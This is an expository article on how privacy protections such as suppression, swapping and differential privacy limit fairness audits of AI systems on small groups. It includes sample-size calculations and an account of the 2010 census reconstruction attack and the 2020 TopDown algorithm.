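# Privacy protection and the auditing of AI behavior on small groups

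## Subgroup audits and the main methods of privacy protection

A subgroup audit tests whether a system's errors or outcomes differ for a particular group of people. Auditors run these tests on software that screens applicants, reads medical scans or recognizes faces, and they often compare groups by a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. They need data about the people in each group, but the companies and statistical agencies that hold it usually have to keep facts about identifiable people out of whatever they publish. Statisticians call the methods for doing this disclosure avoidance, and these methods blur or remove figures about small groups first.

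Suppose a system has a million users and makes an error for 3% of them, but the error rate is 30% in a group that makes up 0.5% of users. The system then fails 30,000 people, including 1,500 of the group's 5,000 members, and the error rate for everyone else is about 2.86%. If the developer brought the group's rate down to that level, the overall rate would fall from 3.00% to 2.86%. An estimate of the overall rate from 10,000 test users has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement, so a developer who watched only the average would notice neither the failure nor the fix.

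Real systems have gaps of this kind. *CIFA* (2026), a paper on auditing face analysis, cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. This group appears only when the auditor combines skin color with sex. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in medical images, and searched for groups beyond those in the patient records. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups found. Some of that spread may come from differences in how common the condition was in each group (8% to 61%). But in one group the model flagged 98% of the diseased cases and more than 98% of the healthy ones.

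To find such a failure, an auditor has to know who belongs to the group, and often nobody has recorded this. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures in medical imaging do not always follow the traits that developers have on record. The auditor also needs to know what the system decided about each person and what the right decision was. Comparing accuracy is not enough. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026), on police face recognition, shows that two groups can have identical accuracy while one has far more false matches and the other more missed ones. Finally, the sample has to include enough members of the group. In the example, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about 50 members, with 15 errors among them, while a sample of 200 would contain one member.

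*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will not generally perform equally well for all of them, because the groups' data differ. An auditor who finds a performance gap therefore has reason to investigate it before blaming the model, and the investigation requires more data about the same few people.

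### Four people in a table

An outside auditor often sees the data as a published table. Suppose a city uses software to screen applications for a housing benefit, and counts the applicants by district and by group. It also publishes totals: 450 applicants in North, 600 in Center and 300 in South, with 1,245 from the majority and 105 from a minority across the three districts. The first row below gives the true counts, and the other rows show what the city might publish instead.

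| Treatment | North, majority | North, minority | Center, majority | Center, minority | South, majority | South, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | 38 | 537 | 63 | 296 | 4 |
| Suppression | withheld | withheld | 537 | 63 | withheld | withheld |
| Rounding with a threshold | 410 | 40 | 535 | 65 | 295 | withheld |
| Merging Center and South | 412 | 38 | 833 | 67 | in Center | in Center |
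| Swapping | 412 | 38 | 535 | 65 | 298 | 2 |
| Noise | 411 | 39 | 537 | 62 | 297 | 6 |

The last cell of the first row poses the privacy risk. If a companion table showed that the software had flagged all four minority applicants in South for suspected fraud, anyone who knew one of them would know that person had been flagged, even though the tables gave no names.

Suppression means withholding a figure, usually because it is based on too few people; Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, gives counts below five as an example. Hiding only the 4 doesn't work, because a reader can subtract 296 from 300 to recover it. Hiding the 296 as well doesn't help, because the minority column still gives 105 − 38 − 63 = 4. The city has to withhold a rectangle of four cells, which is called complementary or secondary suppression. A reader can then establish only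 that the South cell is between 0 and 42. To protect four people, the city has removed the table's detail on 750. Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* that if a reader can infer one hidden cell from another table, they may be able to recover all the others by addition and subtraction.

Coarsening means publishing less detail, by rounding, merging groups or using ranges. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a "10-5 rule", which is to suppress counts below ten and round the rest to the nearest five. The third row follows this rule. Even if the city rounds its totals too, a reader can still use the row and column together to work out that the missing cell holds between one and six people.

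Merging districts protects the four minority applicants in South better. The merged count of 67 is also true, as the Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) says of coarsened figures in general. But merging can hide errors from the auditor. If the software wrongly rejected all four minority applicants in South and three of the 63 in Center, the merged table would show seven wrong rejections among 67 people, about 10%, with no sign of a problem in South. Researchers use the term "fairness gerrymandering", which also appears in *CIFA*, for cases where a model passes on coarse groups but fails on finer ones inside them.

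Swapping means exchanging attributes or locations between similar records before publication. The US Census Bureau did this with matched records in the 1990 census, according to the glossary in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control*. In the fifth row, two minority applicants from South have traded districts with two similar majority applicants from Center. Every total stays correct and the table looks exact, but neither a reader nor an auditor can tell whether the 2 people shown in South really live there. The auditor also has no margin of error to work with unless the city discloses how much it swapped.

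The last row comes from adding a random number to each cell. Every cell stays visible and any of them may be slightly wrong, but the city can state the likely size of the error. Official documents use "noise" more broadly than everyday speech does. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones.

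Publishers often post-process noisy results so that counts are whole, non-negative and add up. In draft guidelines, since replaced by a final version of March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) showed that turning negative counts into zeros introduces a systematic error that grows with the noise. This adjustment raises counts that the noise pushed below zero but doesn't lower counts that the noise pushed up, so very small counts come out too high on average.

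### Differential privacy

Adding random numbers hides people only if the numbers are large enough, and differential privacy is a way to say how large. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different or absent. The idea dates from 2006. In its current form, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, state it, a randomized procedure M satisfies the guarantee if

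Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ by one person, and for every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength. At ε = 0.1 one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000, which on paper is hardly a limit at all.

Differential privacy allows people to learn about groups. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study that finds smoking is linked to lung disease, from which readers conclude that Alice, a known smoker, is at risk. They would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not taken part, so differential privacy permits it. An audit result such as "the system fails 30% of this group" is the same kind of finding, at least when the group is large.

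The amount of noise to add to a result depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one person's presence can change it. The sensitivity is 1 for a single count, and also for the city's six cells taken together, because each applicant is in only one of them. For sums of money, a publisher first has to cap each person's contribution, or one rich applicant could change the result without limit. The standard method for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero, falls off exponentially on both sides, and has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

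The South cell shows why this works. If the published figure is 6 and the true count is 4, the noise was +2, which has a probability density proportional to e^(−2ε). If one of those four people had never applied, the noise must have been +3, with a density proportional to e^(−3ε). The ratio of these densities is e^ε, the maximum the definition allows. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 95% of draws fall within 3 of zero.

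Each further publication about the same people weakens their protection. The values of ε add up, so a publisher can fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the results. If ten tables share a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the standard deviation on every count rises to 14. The South cell in such a table could easily read −10 or 20. An auditor who wants to compare several outcomes across several versions of a system soon faces this problem. However, post-processing never weakens the guarantee, so the city can compute its totals by adding up the noisy cells without using more of the budget.

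All this assumes that a trusted data holder counts correctly and then adds noise, which is called central differential privacy. In the local version, each person randomizes their own answer before handing it over. The classic method is randomized response, which social scientists devised for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behavior. Each applicant is asked whether they belong to the minority. They tell the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise give the opposite answer. The city knows this probability, so it can correct for the false answers on average. But all 300 applicants in South now add noise to the count, including the 296 in the majority. The standard error on the count of four is about 17, compared with 1.4 in the central version at the same ε. Local privacy means applicants don't have to trust anyone with their true answers, but the noise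 is too large for an auditor to learn anything about a group this small.

### Why small groups fare worst

Hawes and colleagues observe that the more a person's characteristics differ from those of the people nearby, the easier that person is to single out. *Disclosure Control*, from Scotland's census office, gives the extreme example of an area with one Chinese resident, where a table of ethnicity against any other trait reveals that trait for the resident. Rare combinations of ordinary traits can identify people just as well. Latanya Sweeney, whose work the NIST draft summarizes, found that sex, zip code and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population.

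Privacy protection also does most of its damage to data on small groups. Suppression thresholds remove only small cells, and merging combines small cells with neighboring ones. Laplace noise has the same absolute size everywhere, so it distorts small counts proportionally more. A standard deviation of 1.4 is 35% of a count of four but 0.3% of a count of 537. The NIST draft illustrates this with counts by race in one Massachusetts census district. At ε = 1, the margin of error for American Indians is larger than their number, so the noise could reduce their reported count to zero, while the same margin hardly matters for the larger groups.

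Better engineering can reduce this conflict but can't remove it, because in a very small group, what the auditor wants to learn is close to what the protection is meant to hide. A guarantee of ε for one person weakens to 4ε for four people together, so at ε = 1 the presence or absence of all four applicants in South could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 55. Even with this weaker guarantee, the count would still be noisy. An audit can report a failure rate among 5,000 people almost exactly, since no single member has much influence on it, but an exact rate among four would expose something about each of them.

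A privacy system could give more protection to exposed people and less to everyone else. Hawes and colleagues favor systems that can do this, because uniform protection gives some records more than they need and loses accuracy unnecessarily. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final NIST guidelines, likewise says that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise. This is sensible privacy policy, but the added noise makes those groups even harder to audit.

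### Who may see the data, and what may leave the room

People arguing about privacy often confuse two decisions. The first is who may see individual records, and under what conditions. The second is which results may be released to people without that access. The US National Academies have long treated these as different tools, called restricted access and restricted data.

U.S. statistical agencies keep the two separate in practice. Outside researchers can work with confidential census records in secure Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The U.S. Census Bureau does not count these researchers' reports as its own publications, so the reports may use disclosure-avoidance methods that the bureau's own tables may not, provided they carry a disclaimer. The U.S. Department of Commerce likewise exempts data that its two statistical agencies and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share with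 one another under certain laws, because such sharing is not dissemination.

An auditor with access to the city's records can count the four applicants in South exactly, without any added noise, read their files and establish that the software wrongly rejected all of them. An auditor who has only the published table cannot establish this. The auditor with access may well not be allowed to publish "four out of four", but can still report the finding to the city or to a regulator with the right to see it.

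Confusing the two also leads people to expect too much from noise. A differentially private table protects applicants from its readers but does not secure the files behind it. According to the NIST draft, a breach that leaks the raw data nullifies the guarantee. Local differential privacy is the exception, because the city never receives the true answers. But an auditor with full access to the city's files would find the same randomized answers and could not recover the four people from them either.

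## How small a failure an audit can detect through privacy noise

Every audit has a detection limit, the smallest group or the smallest difference in error rates it can reliably detect. Privacy noise and small samples both raise this limit, and a short calculation can separate their effects.

Suppose a system makes errors for 5% of its users, and the auditor knows this figure well because there are so many users. In one group the true error rate is 15%. The auditor learns how many errors occurred among n members of the group and has to decide whether the group's rate differs from 5%. The auditor uses a two-sided test and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when a group's rate really is 5%, split equally between rates that look too high and rates that look too low. The test's power is its chance of catching a real failure, and a common target is 80%.

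### One group and one error count

If each of n people faces an error with probability p, the observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a group at the baseline this is √(0.0475/n), and the auditor raises the alarm when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above 5%. For a group at 15% the standard error is √(0.1275/n), and the observed rate clears the alarm line 80% of the time if the line lies 0.84 standard errors below 15%. Both distances have to fit into the ten-point gap between the two rates:

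1.96·√(0.0475/n) + 0.84·√(0.1275/n) = 0.10

The solution is n = 53. The alarm line is then 10.9%, so the auditor needs six errors to raise an alarm. A group with a 15% error rate averages about eight.

Now suppose the data holder adds Laplace noise to the error count. The noise has variance 2/ε², and dividing the count by n turns this into a variance of 2/(εn)² in the rate. The noise is independent of who happened to be in the sample, so the variances add:

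1.96·√(0.0475/n + 2/(εn)²) + 0.84·√(0.1275/n + 2/(εn)²) = 0.10

At ε = 1 the audit needs 75 people, and at ε = 0.1 about 425. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 and ln 3 as typical values of ε, but adds that Apple has reported using 4 or 8. At ε = 4 the audit needs 55 people, almost the same as with no noise.

These figures rely on a normal approximation to error counts, which is poor when errors are rare. Awan and Slavković (2018), in *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data*, simulated samples of 30 people at ε = 1 and found that the approximation produces too many false alarms at low baseline rates. Here too, a group of 53 at the baseline rate has six or more errors 4.8% of the time, nearly twice the 2.5% that the auditor meant to allow on that side. With exact distributions, the audit needs 67 people without noise,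 80 at ε = 1 and still about 425 at ε = 0.1. The noise at ε = 1 therefore adds about 13 people, not the 22 implied by the approximation. Awan and Slavković also derived the most powerful test possible under differential privacy. In their simulations it performed only modestly better than the normal approximation, so better statistical methods won't reduce the required group sizes much.

The next table gives the lowest true error rate that the audit would catch 80% of the time, again using the normal approximation and a 5% baseline.

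| People in the group | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 18% | 85% |
| 200 | 9.8% | 10.2% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

The example makes the auditor's task easier in a few ways. It assumes that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the case where the auditor has to sample both groups. For these rates, the formula requires about 260 people, 160 of them from the smaller group. The formula is also more cautious. Even with a known baseline it would require 100 people instead of 53, because it uses the larger spread of the 15% group for both distances. In addition, n includes only people for whom the error was possible. If the auditor is counting eligible applicants whom the software rejected, and a fifth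 of the group is eligible, a sample of 53 eligible people requires a group of 265.

The auditor also needs to know the group's size. If the data holder treats that size as private too and splits the privacy budget equally between the two counts, the requirement at ε = 1 rises from 75 to about 112.

### When noise outweighs chance

Sampling error in a rate shrinks as 1/√n, while privacy error shrinks as 1/(εn). Doubling the group therefore halves the privacy error but reduces the sampling error by only 29%. The two are equal when p(1 − p)/n = 2/(εn)², that is, at

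n = 2/(ε²p(1 − p))

At an error rate of 10%, privacy noise outweighs chance variation until the group has about 22 people at ε = 1, or about 2,200 at ε = 0.1. When errors are rare, noise outweighs chance variation until the group contains about 2/ε² errors, which is two at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.1.

Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, find the same two rates of decline for ratios between groups. They argue that privacy noise does the most damage where the statistics were already fragile, so any finding lost to the noise was never firm. This is about right at ε = 1, since in a group of 20 a difference of a few errors proves little with or without noise. But the argument fails for mid-sized groups at ε = 0.1. In a group of 400, sixty errors where the baseline predicts twenty would be an unmistakable failure without the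 noise, but the noisy audit would miss it about one time in four.

Their examples come from medical studies. In an aspirin trial with about 22,000 participants and 293 heart attacks, noise at ε = 0.5 widened the confidence interval for the relative risk (the ratio of the two groups' rates) from 0.26 to 0.30. In a 1948 trial of streptomycin with 107 tuberculosis patients, the average width went from 0.46 to 141, but that average is misleading. The widths fit noise of scale 2/ε, as if the trial's two counts had shared the privacy budget. At that scale, roughly one draw in 20,000 reduces the control group's count of 38 survivors to one or fewer, and these rare draws account for nearly all of the average. A typical interval is about 1.1 wide, which is still more than twice the width without noise.

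Other results also look better for large samples than for small ones. In *Differentially Private Chi-Squared Hypothesis Testing*, Gaboardi, Lim and colleagues (2016) found that their private tests on two-by-two tables needed fewer than 3,000 additional people to match the power of ordinary tests. This was better than they had expected, and they attribute it to sampling error being larger than the privacy noise. Adding 3,000 people is a small change to a national survey, but many of the groups that auditors worry about have fewer than 3,000 members.

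De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested whether an average differs from a fixed value, using Gaussian noise and samples of 15, 100 and 500 people. The parameter μ sets the strength of protection, much as ε does, and the paper reports that the noise has almost no effect on power at μ ≥ 1 for all three sample sizes. This is right for 100 and 500 people, but for 15 it seems inconsistent with the paper's own formula, which gives a 78% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 without noise and a 43% chance at μ = 1.

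### Several breakdowns of the same people

So far the data holder has published one count. An audit usually covers many groups, and the cost depends on whether they overlap.

If the groups are separate, such as age bands, the data holder can use the full ε for every band, as the city could for its six cells. But if the guarantee also has to hide which group a person belongs to, changing one record can lower one count and raise another. *Differentially private ratio statistics* (Shoham and Ligett, 2025) deals with this in a footnote by splitting the budget, which doubles the noise. In the running example, this raises the requirement at ε = 1 from 75 people to about 111, however many separate groups there are.

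An audit needs much larger groups when the groups overlap. A disabled woman of 70 is counted in the breakdowns by sex, age and disability, so these counts have to share one privacy budget, ε. If m counts split ε equally, the Laplace noise on each has variance 2(m/ε)², the rule that *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) applies to business statistics. Twenty overlapping breakdowns that split ε = 1 equally get 0.05 each. The standard deviation of the noise is then 28 errors, and the audit needs about 820 people in each group it checks, compared with 75 for a single breakdown.

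Tighter accounting reduces the number of people required. Adding up the values of ε assumes the worst case for every count at once. With Gaussian noise, the data holder can instead set the noise by the straight-line distance that one person can move the whole list of counts. Someone who appears in 20 counts changes each by one, so the total change is 20 but the distance is only √20, or about 4.5. The guarantee must then include a small allowance δ, by which a probability may exceed the e^ε limit. With δ at one in 100,000 and ε = 1 for the whole release, the exact condition that Shoham and Ligett quote gives a standard deviation of about 17 on each count. This lowers the requirement from 820 people to about 500.

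Gaussian noise is worse than Laplace noise when a release has few breakdowns. On a single count, its standard deviation would be 3.7, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise, and the two are equal at about seven breakdowns. An auditor who has a say in the release should therefore settle the number of breakdowns before anyone chooses the type of noise.

### When each person adds the noise

Local differential privacy, in which people randomize their own answers, has a far higher detection limit. Take a million users, of whom 1,000 belong to a certain group, and ask each whether they belong. With randomized response at ε = 1 they tell the truth 73% of the time. Even if nobody belonged to the group, about 269,000 people would say yes. The 1,000 real members raise the expected number of yes answers by 462, while chance alone moves it up or down by about 443. To turn yes answers into members the auditor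 has to divide by 0.462, so the standard error of the estimated group size is 443/0.462, or about 960. In general, with N people it is

√(N·e^ε)/(e^ε − 1)

A 95% interval for the size of this group would run from below zero to about 2,900, so the auditor can't establish that the group exists, let alone estimate its error rate.

The auditor does better if the company already knows who is in the group and people randomize only their answer about whether an error occurred. The 999,000 people outside the group then add no noise. To distinguish a 15% error rate from a 5% one, the auditor needs about 780 group members at ε = 1 and about 78,000 at ε = 0.1. Unlike in the central version, the privacy error shrinks only as 1/√n, the same rate as the sampling error, so it remains the larger of the two however big the group is.

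Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose local randomization as one way for a platform to give data to an auditor. In their tests, it gave accurate fairness estimates at ε = 10, a setting at which a single yes-or-no answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being false. The estimates became less accurate at smaller values of ε.

### Searching many groups

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which group the system fails has to test many, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Among 100 groups with nothing wrong, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags five on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a group has to look much worse before the auditor raises the alarm. Without any privacy noise, testing 100 groups instead of one raises the number of people needed per group from 67 to about 150.

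The sample an audit needs grows slowly as it checks more groups. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022), a proposal for auditing social media platforms, gives a sufficient sample size that rises with the logarithm of the number of groups. With the paper's example settings, going from two groups to 200 raises that size by about half. But each user in this scheme belongs to only one group, so the groups don't have to split the privacy budget.

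When the groups overlap, the search requires both a stricter test and more noise, and each increases the number of people needed per group. Suppose 100 overlapping breakdowns share ε = 1, and the auditor tests one group in each. With Laplace noise, each group would need about 8,600 members. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, and a strict test has to allow for them. Gaussian noise with the same δ as before reduces this to about 1,700, still more than ten times what the search needs without noise. Singh and colleagues leave open how to audit many intersecting groups with fewer people by sharing information across them, as pooled estimates for small groups try to do.

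### Compared with a suppression threshold

Suppression limits detection by group size. Suppose the publisher withholds figures for any group with fewer than ten members and publishes the rest exactly. The auditor then gets exact figures for a group of 67, which is better than noise at any ε, but gets no figures for a group of nine, even if the system failed all nine members. With noise at ε = 1 instead, an auditor who knew the group's size would almost certainly detect that failure, because the noise rarely exceeds three errors, far fewer than nine. At ε = 0.1, the noise would hide it.

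If the threshold applies to the errors themselves, the publisher would usually withhold the figure for a group of 53 with a 15% error rate, which averages eight errors. The group needs 82 members for an 80% chance of at least ten errors, almost the same limit as with noise at ε = 1. But the two methods don't provide the same protection. De Fondeville lists thresholds among the traditional techniques that have proved vulnerable to attack. Complementary suppression may also remove larger neighboring cells.

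### Which limit binds

At ε = 1 or above, for a single count or for separate groups, sample size is the main limit on detection for nearly any group large enough to audit. Removing the noise would lower the exact requirement only from 80 people to 67, so an auditor gains more from finding additional members than from arguing for weaker privacy. At ε = 0.1, or when many overlapping breakdowns share a privacy budget of 1, noise is the main limit for groups of up to a few thousand. The auditor then gains most by asking for fewer breakdowns or for a larger share of the budget for the groups that matter most. Shoham and Ligett point out that an analyst can tell which case applies from the published table, without using more of the budget, by comparing the noise's known variance with the estimated sampling variance.

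The smallest failure an audit can detect also depends on what the auditor wants to know. The calculations above use the observed members as a sample to estimate how the system treats similar people in general. If the auditor only wants to know what happened to the 53 people already in the group, and has all their records, there is no sampling error. Privacy noise is then the only limit, at 1.4 errors either way for ε = 1 and 14 for ε = 0.1, compared with the roughly eight errors the system made in this group.

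## Noise in the 2020 US census and its effect on small populations

The US census counts every resident once a decade, and its tables by race, age and place supply the denominators for many rates. An auditor who wants to know what share of a group an automated benefits system reached often has no other source for the group's size. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with differentially private noise to protect these tables. A 2026 order banned the use of such noise.

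### Rebuilding individual records from the 2010 tables

In 2010 the Census Bureau swapped some households between locations and then produced its statistics from the swapped file. It kept that file confidential and released only a 10% sample of the records, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it also published tables from the same file for individual census blocks, the smallest census areas, some of which have a single resident. The Bureau assumed that combining records into tables protected people enough.

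Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), who all worked for the Census Bureau or its contractors at the time of the research, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used software to search for lists of individual records that would reproduce every figure in 34 of the published tables. One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The table of sex by age shows one man aged 67 to 69, the same table for White residents also shows one, and a third table shows that nobody on the block is Hispanic. Anyone who knew a 68-year-old man living there could therefore work out that his record listed him as White and not Hispanic. They found only one set of 16 records that fits all the tables for this block.

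Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier account of the attack, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, each attaching different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much any two reconstructions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables if ages above 21 are grouped into bands of mostly two to five years. Nationally, at most 20.1% of records could differ between reconstructions, and only in race or ethnicity. An attacker could use public tables to do the same calculation and identify the blocks with a single solution. However, that solution is certain to match only the swapped file, which may differ from people's actual answers.

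The rebuilt records have no names. In the second half of the attack, the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to a file that identified people, then added the race and ethnicity from the rebuilt records to that file. They tried this with commercial data from around 2010 and with an extract from the census itself, to simulate an attacker who knew exactly who lived where. With the census extract, they assigned a race and ethnicity to 97% of the people they could check, and were right about 77.9% of them.

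### How much of this was chance

Most people live among neighbors of the same race, so a guess would often be right too. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, criticized the Bureau for not comparing its early results with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks and drew ages and sexes at random. The drawn combination matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of people. Combining the two methods would match all four traits 40.9% of the time, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar argument with real 2010 data.

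Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation lets several guesses match the same resident, while their method uses each resident once. But their national results support the critics. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 76.6% of the time, nearly as often as the attack. With the commercial data, guessing did better than the attack (45.9% versus 41.2%).

The attack was much more accurate than guessing for people who differed from their neighbors. Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people who lived in blocks with a single solution, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and did not have the block's most common race and ethnicity. When the attack produced an answer for one of these people, it was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common race was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix was right 20% of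 the time. The tables would not have allowed such accurate inferences about these people's race if they had not answered the census.

The 95% figure still overstates the danger because it counts only the 2.4 million people for whom the attack gave an answer. The attack correctly exposed about two-thirds of the full 3.4 million. The result for commercial data is also 95%, but it covers only people whom the commercial file placed on the right block. That file matched the census on block, sex and age band for 37% of its records, and a real attacker would not have known which ones.

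Ruggles and Van Riper concede that guessing fails in blocks of fewer than ten people, where their random draws got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched just over 20% of records on all four traits. They attribute much of the remaining error to the age bands in the tables, which hide a person's exact age. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker looking for someone's race may already know their age. They also argue that race, age and sex are not very sensitive and are easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues respond that the same method could reveal same-sex marriages or adopted children, but they did not test this by reconstructing household relationships.

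The attack therefore did not expose most Americans, but it did expose many of the people whom swapping was meant to protect.

### More swapping or added noise

The Bureau could have kept swapping and swapped more records. Abowd and colleagues ran their attack on 2010 data protected in several ways. The first column of figures below shows how often the attack's answers about the exposed group were right when the attacker had accurate information. The other columns show how many reconstructed records matched a real resident on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

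| Protection applied to 2010 data | Correct answers about exposed people | Matching records, all blocks | Matching records, blocks of 1–9 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 95% | 92% | 74% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 78% | 63% | 53% |
| Noise system used in 2020 | 22% | 37% | 8% |

Only the noise system reduced the attack's accuracy to about that of a proportional guess. When half of all households were swapped, the attack was still right three times in four, and according to Abowd and colleagues, swapping at that rate made most published statistics far less accurate than the noise system did. Suppression would have been worse for people drawing voting districts, because the 1980 census rules would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables.

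The last column is a concern for anyone who uses block data to study a small group, because only 8% of the noise system's records matched a real resident in blocks with fewer than ten people. The 2010 figures were also inexact, since swapping had left about a quarter of the records in these blocks without a match. Users could not allow for this error because the Bureau kept its swapping rates secret.

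Christ, Radway and Bellovin compared swapping with differential privacy in 2022, focusing on racial minorities. They showed mathematically that swapping causes larger errors in places whose racial mix differs more from the whole population's. In their experiments, differential privacy represented minorities about as accurately as swapping did and protected privacy more strongly. Differential privacy gives everyone the same guarantee, but they found that swapping "places a disproportionate privacy burden on minority groups", because members of these groups are more likely to remain identifiable.

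### The TopDown Algorithm

The noise system's main component is the TopDown Algorithm, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. The algorithm takes the census file, after the Bureau has corrected errors and filled gaps, and produces a new file with one artificial record per person. The Bureau makes its tables from this new file. The description below covers the version used for the redistricting data, the counts that states use to draw voting districts.

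The algorithm first sorts people into cells by census block, type of residence, whether they are adults or children, whether they are Hispanic, and race. With eight types of residence and 63 combinations of races, there are 2,016 possible cells in each block, or about 11.9 billion across the 5.9 million blocks. The population is 331 million, so at least 97% of the cells are empty.

The Bureau keeps a few counts exact: the total population of each state and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. The number of people living in a block's housing units and group quarters is not exact.

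The algorithm then adds noise to counts at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. At each level it measures several overlapping sets of counts, such as total population, population by race, and counts for all 2,016 cells. The noise comes from a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Everyone appears at every level, so all these measurements share one privacy budget. The Bureau expresses the budget as ρ (rho), which suits this type of noise better than ε because the shares add up. A set of counts with a share ρ receives noise with a standard deviation of up to 1/√ρ.

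The final privacy budget for the redistricting data was ρ = 2.63. A set of counts given 1% of that budget would have noise with a standard deviation of about 6, and a set given 10% would have a standard deviation of about 2. With a standard conversion and a δ of one in ten billion, the full budget corresponds to an ε of about 18. That is nominally a very weak guarantee, although Abowd and colleagues warn in their TopDown paper that a single pair of ε and δ values gives a very incomplete picture. The guarantee can also be judged by imagining an attacker who knows every record but one and tests a single theory about that last record. If the attacker accepts a 5% chance of confirming a false theory, the noisy measurements would let them confirm a true one at most about 74% of the time. They would do worse with a theory about race alone, since only some of the measurements involve race.

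Both this calculation and the Bureau's own accounting leave out whatever the exact counts reveal. Partly for such reasons, *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the algorithm's effect on redistricting, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

The noisy measurements include negative numbers and don't add up, so the last stage is post-processing. The algorithm starts with the nation and finds the set of non-negative counts that best fits the national measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It rounds these counts to whole numbers and holds them fixed. Then it does the same for the states, whose counts must add up to the national figures, then for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks (Abowd and Hawes, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, 2022).

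The boundaries of reservations and other tribal areas can cut across the counties and tracts in this hierarchy, so a reservation's count may combine errors from many separate pieces. To reduce this problem, the algorithm divides each state that contains tribal areas into two branches, one for all of its tribal areas and one for the rest of the state. The Bureau also considered keeping the combined population of each state's tribal areas exact, but decided against it in November 2020, according to the National Congress of American Indians' *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021). Nor did it grant tribal leaders' request to keep the count for each individual area exact.

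The Bureau tuned the system so that, in places with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group would be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. Of the 617 tribal areas that the National Congress of American Indians examined, 353 had fewer than 500 people, so the target did not apply to them.

### How a ban on negative counts moves people

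In a hypothetical tract of ten blocks, forty Native Americans live in one block and none live in the other nine. The noise on each block is −2, 0 or +2, with equal probability, so an empty block's measurement averages zero. If the algorithm changes −2 to 0, that average rises to 0.67, and the nine empty blocks gain an average of six people in total. A block with one resident would average 1.33, because a measurement of −1 would also become 0.

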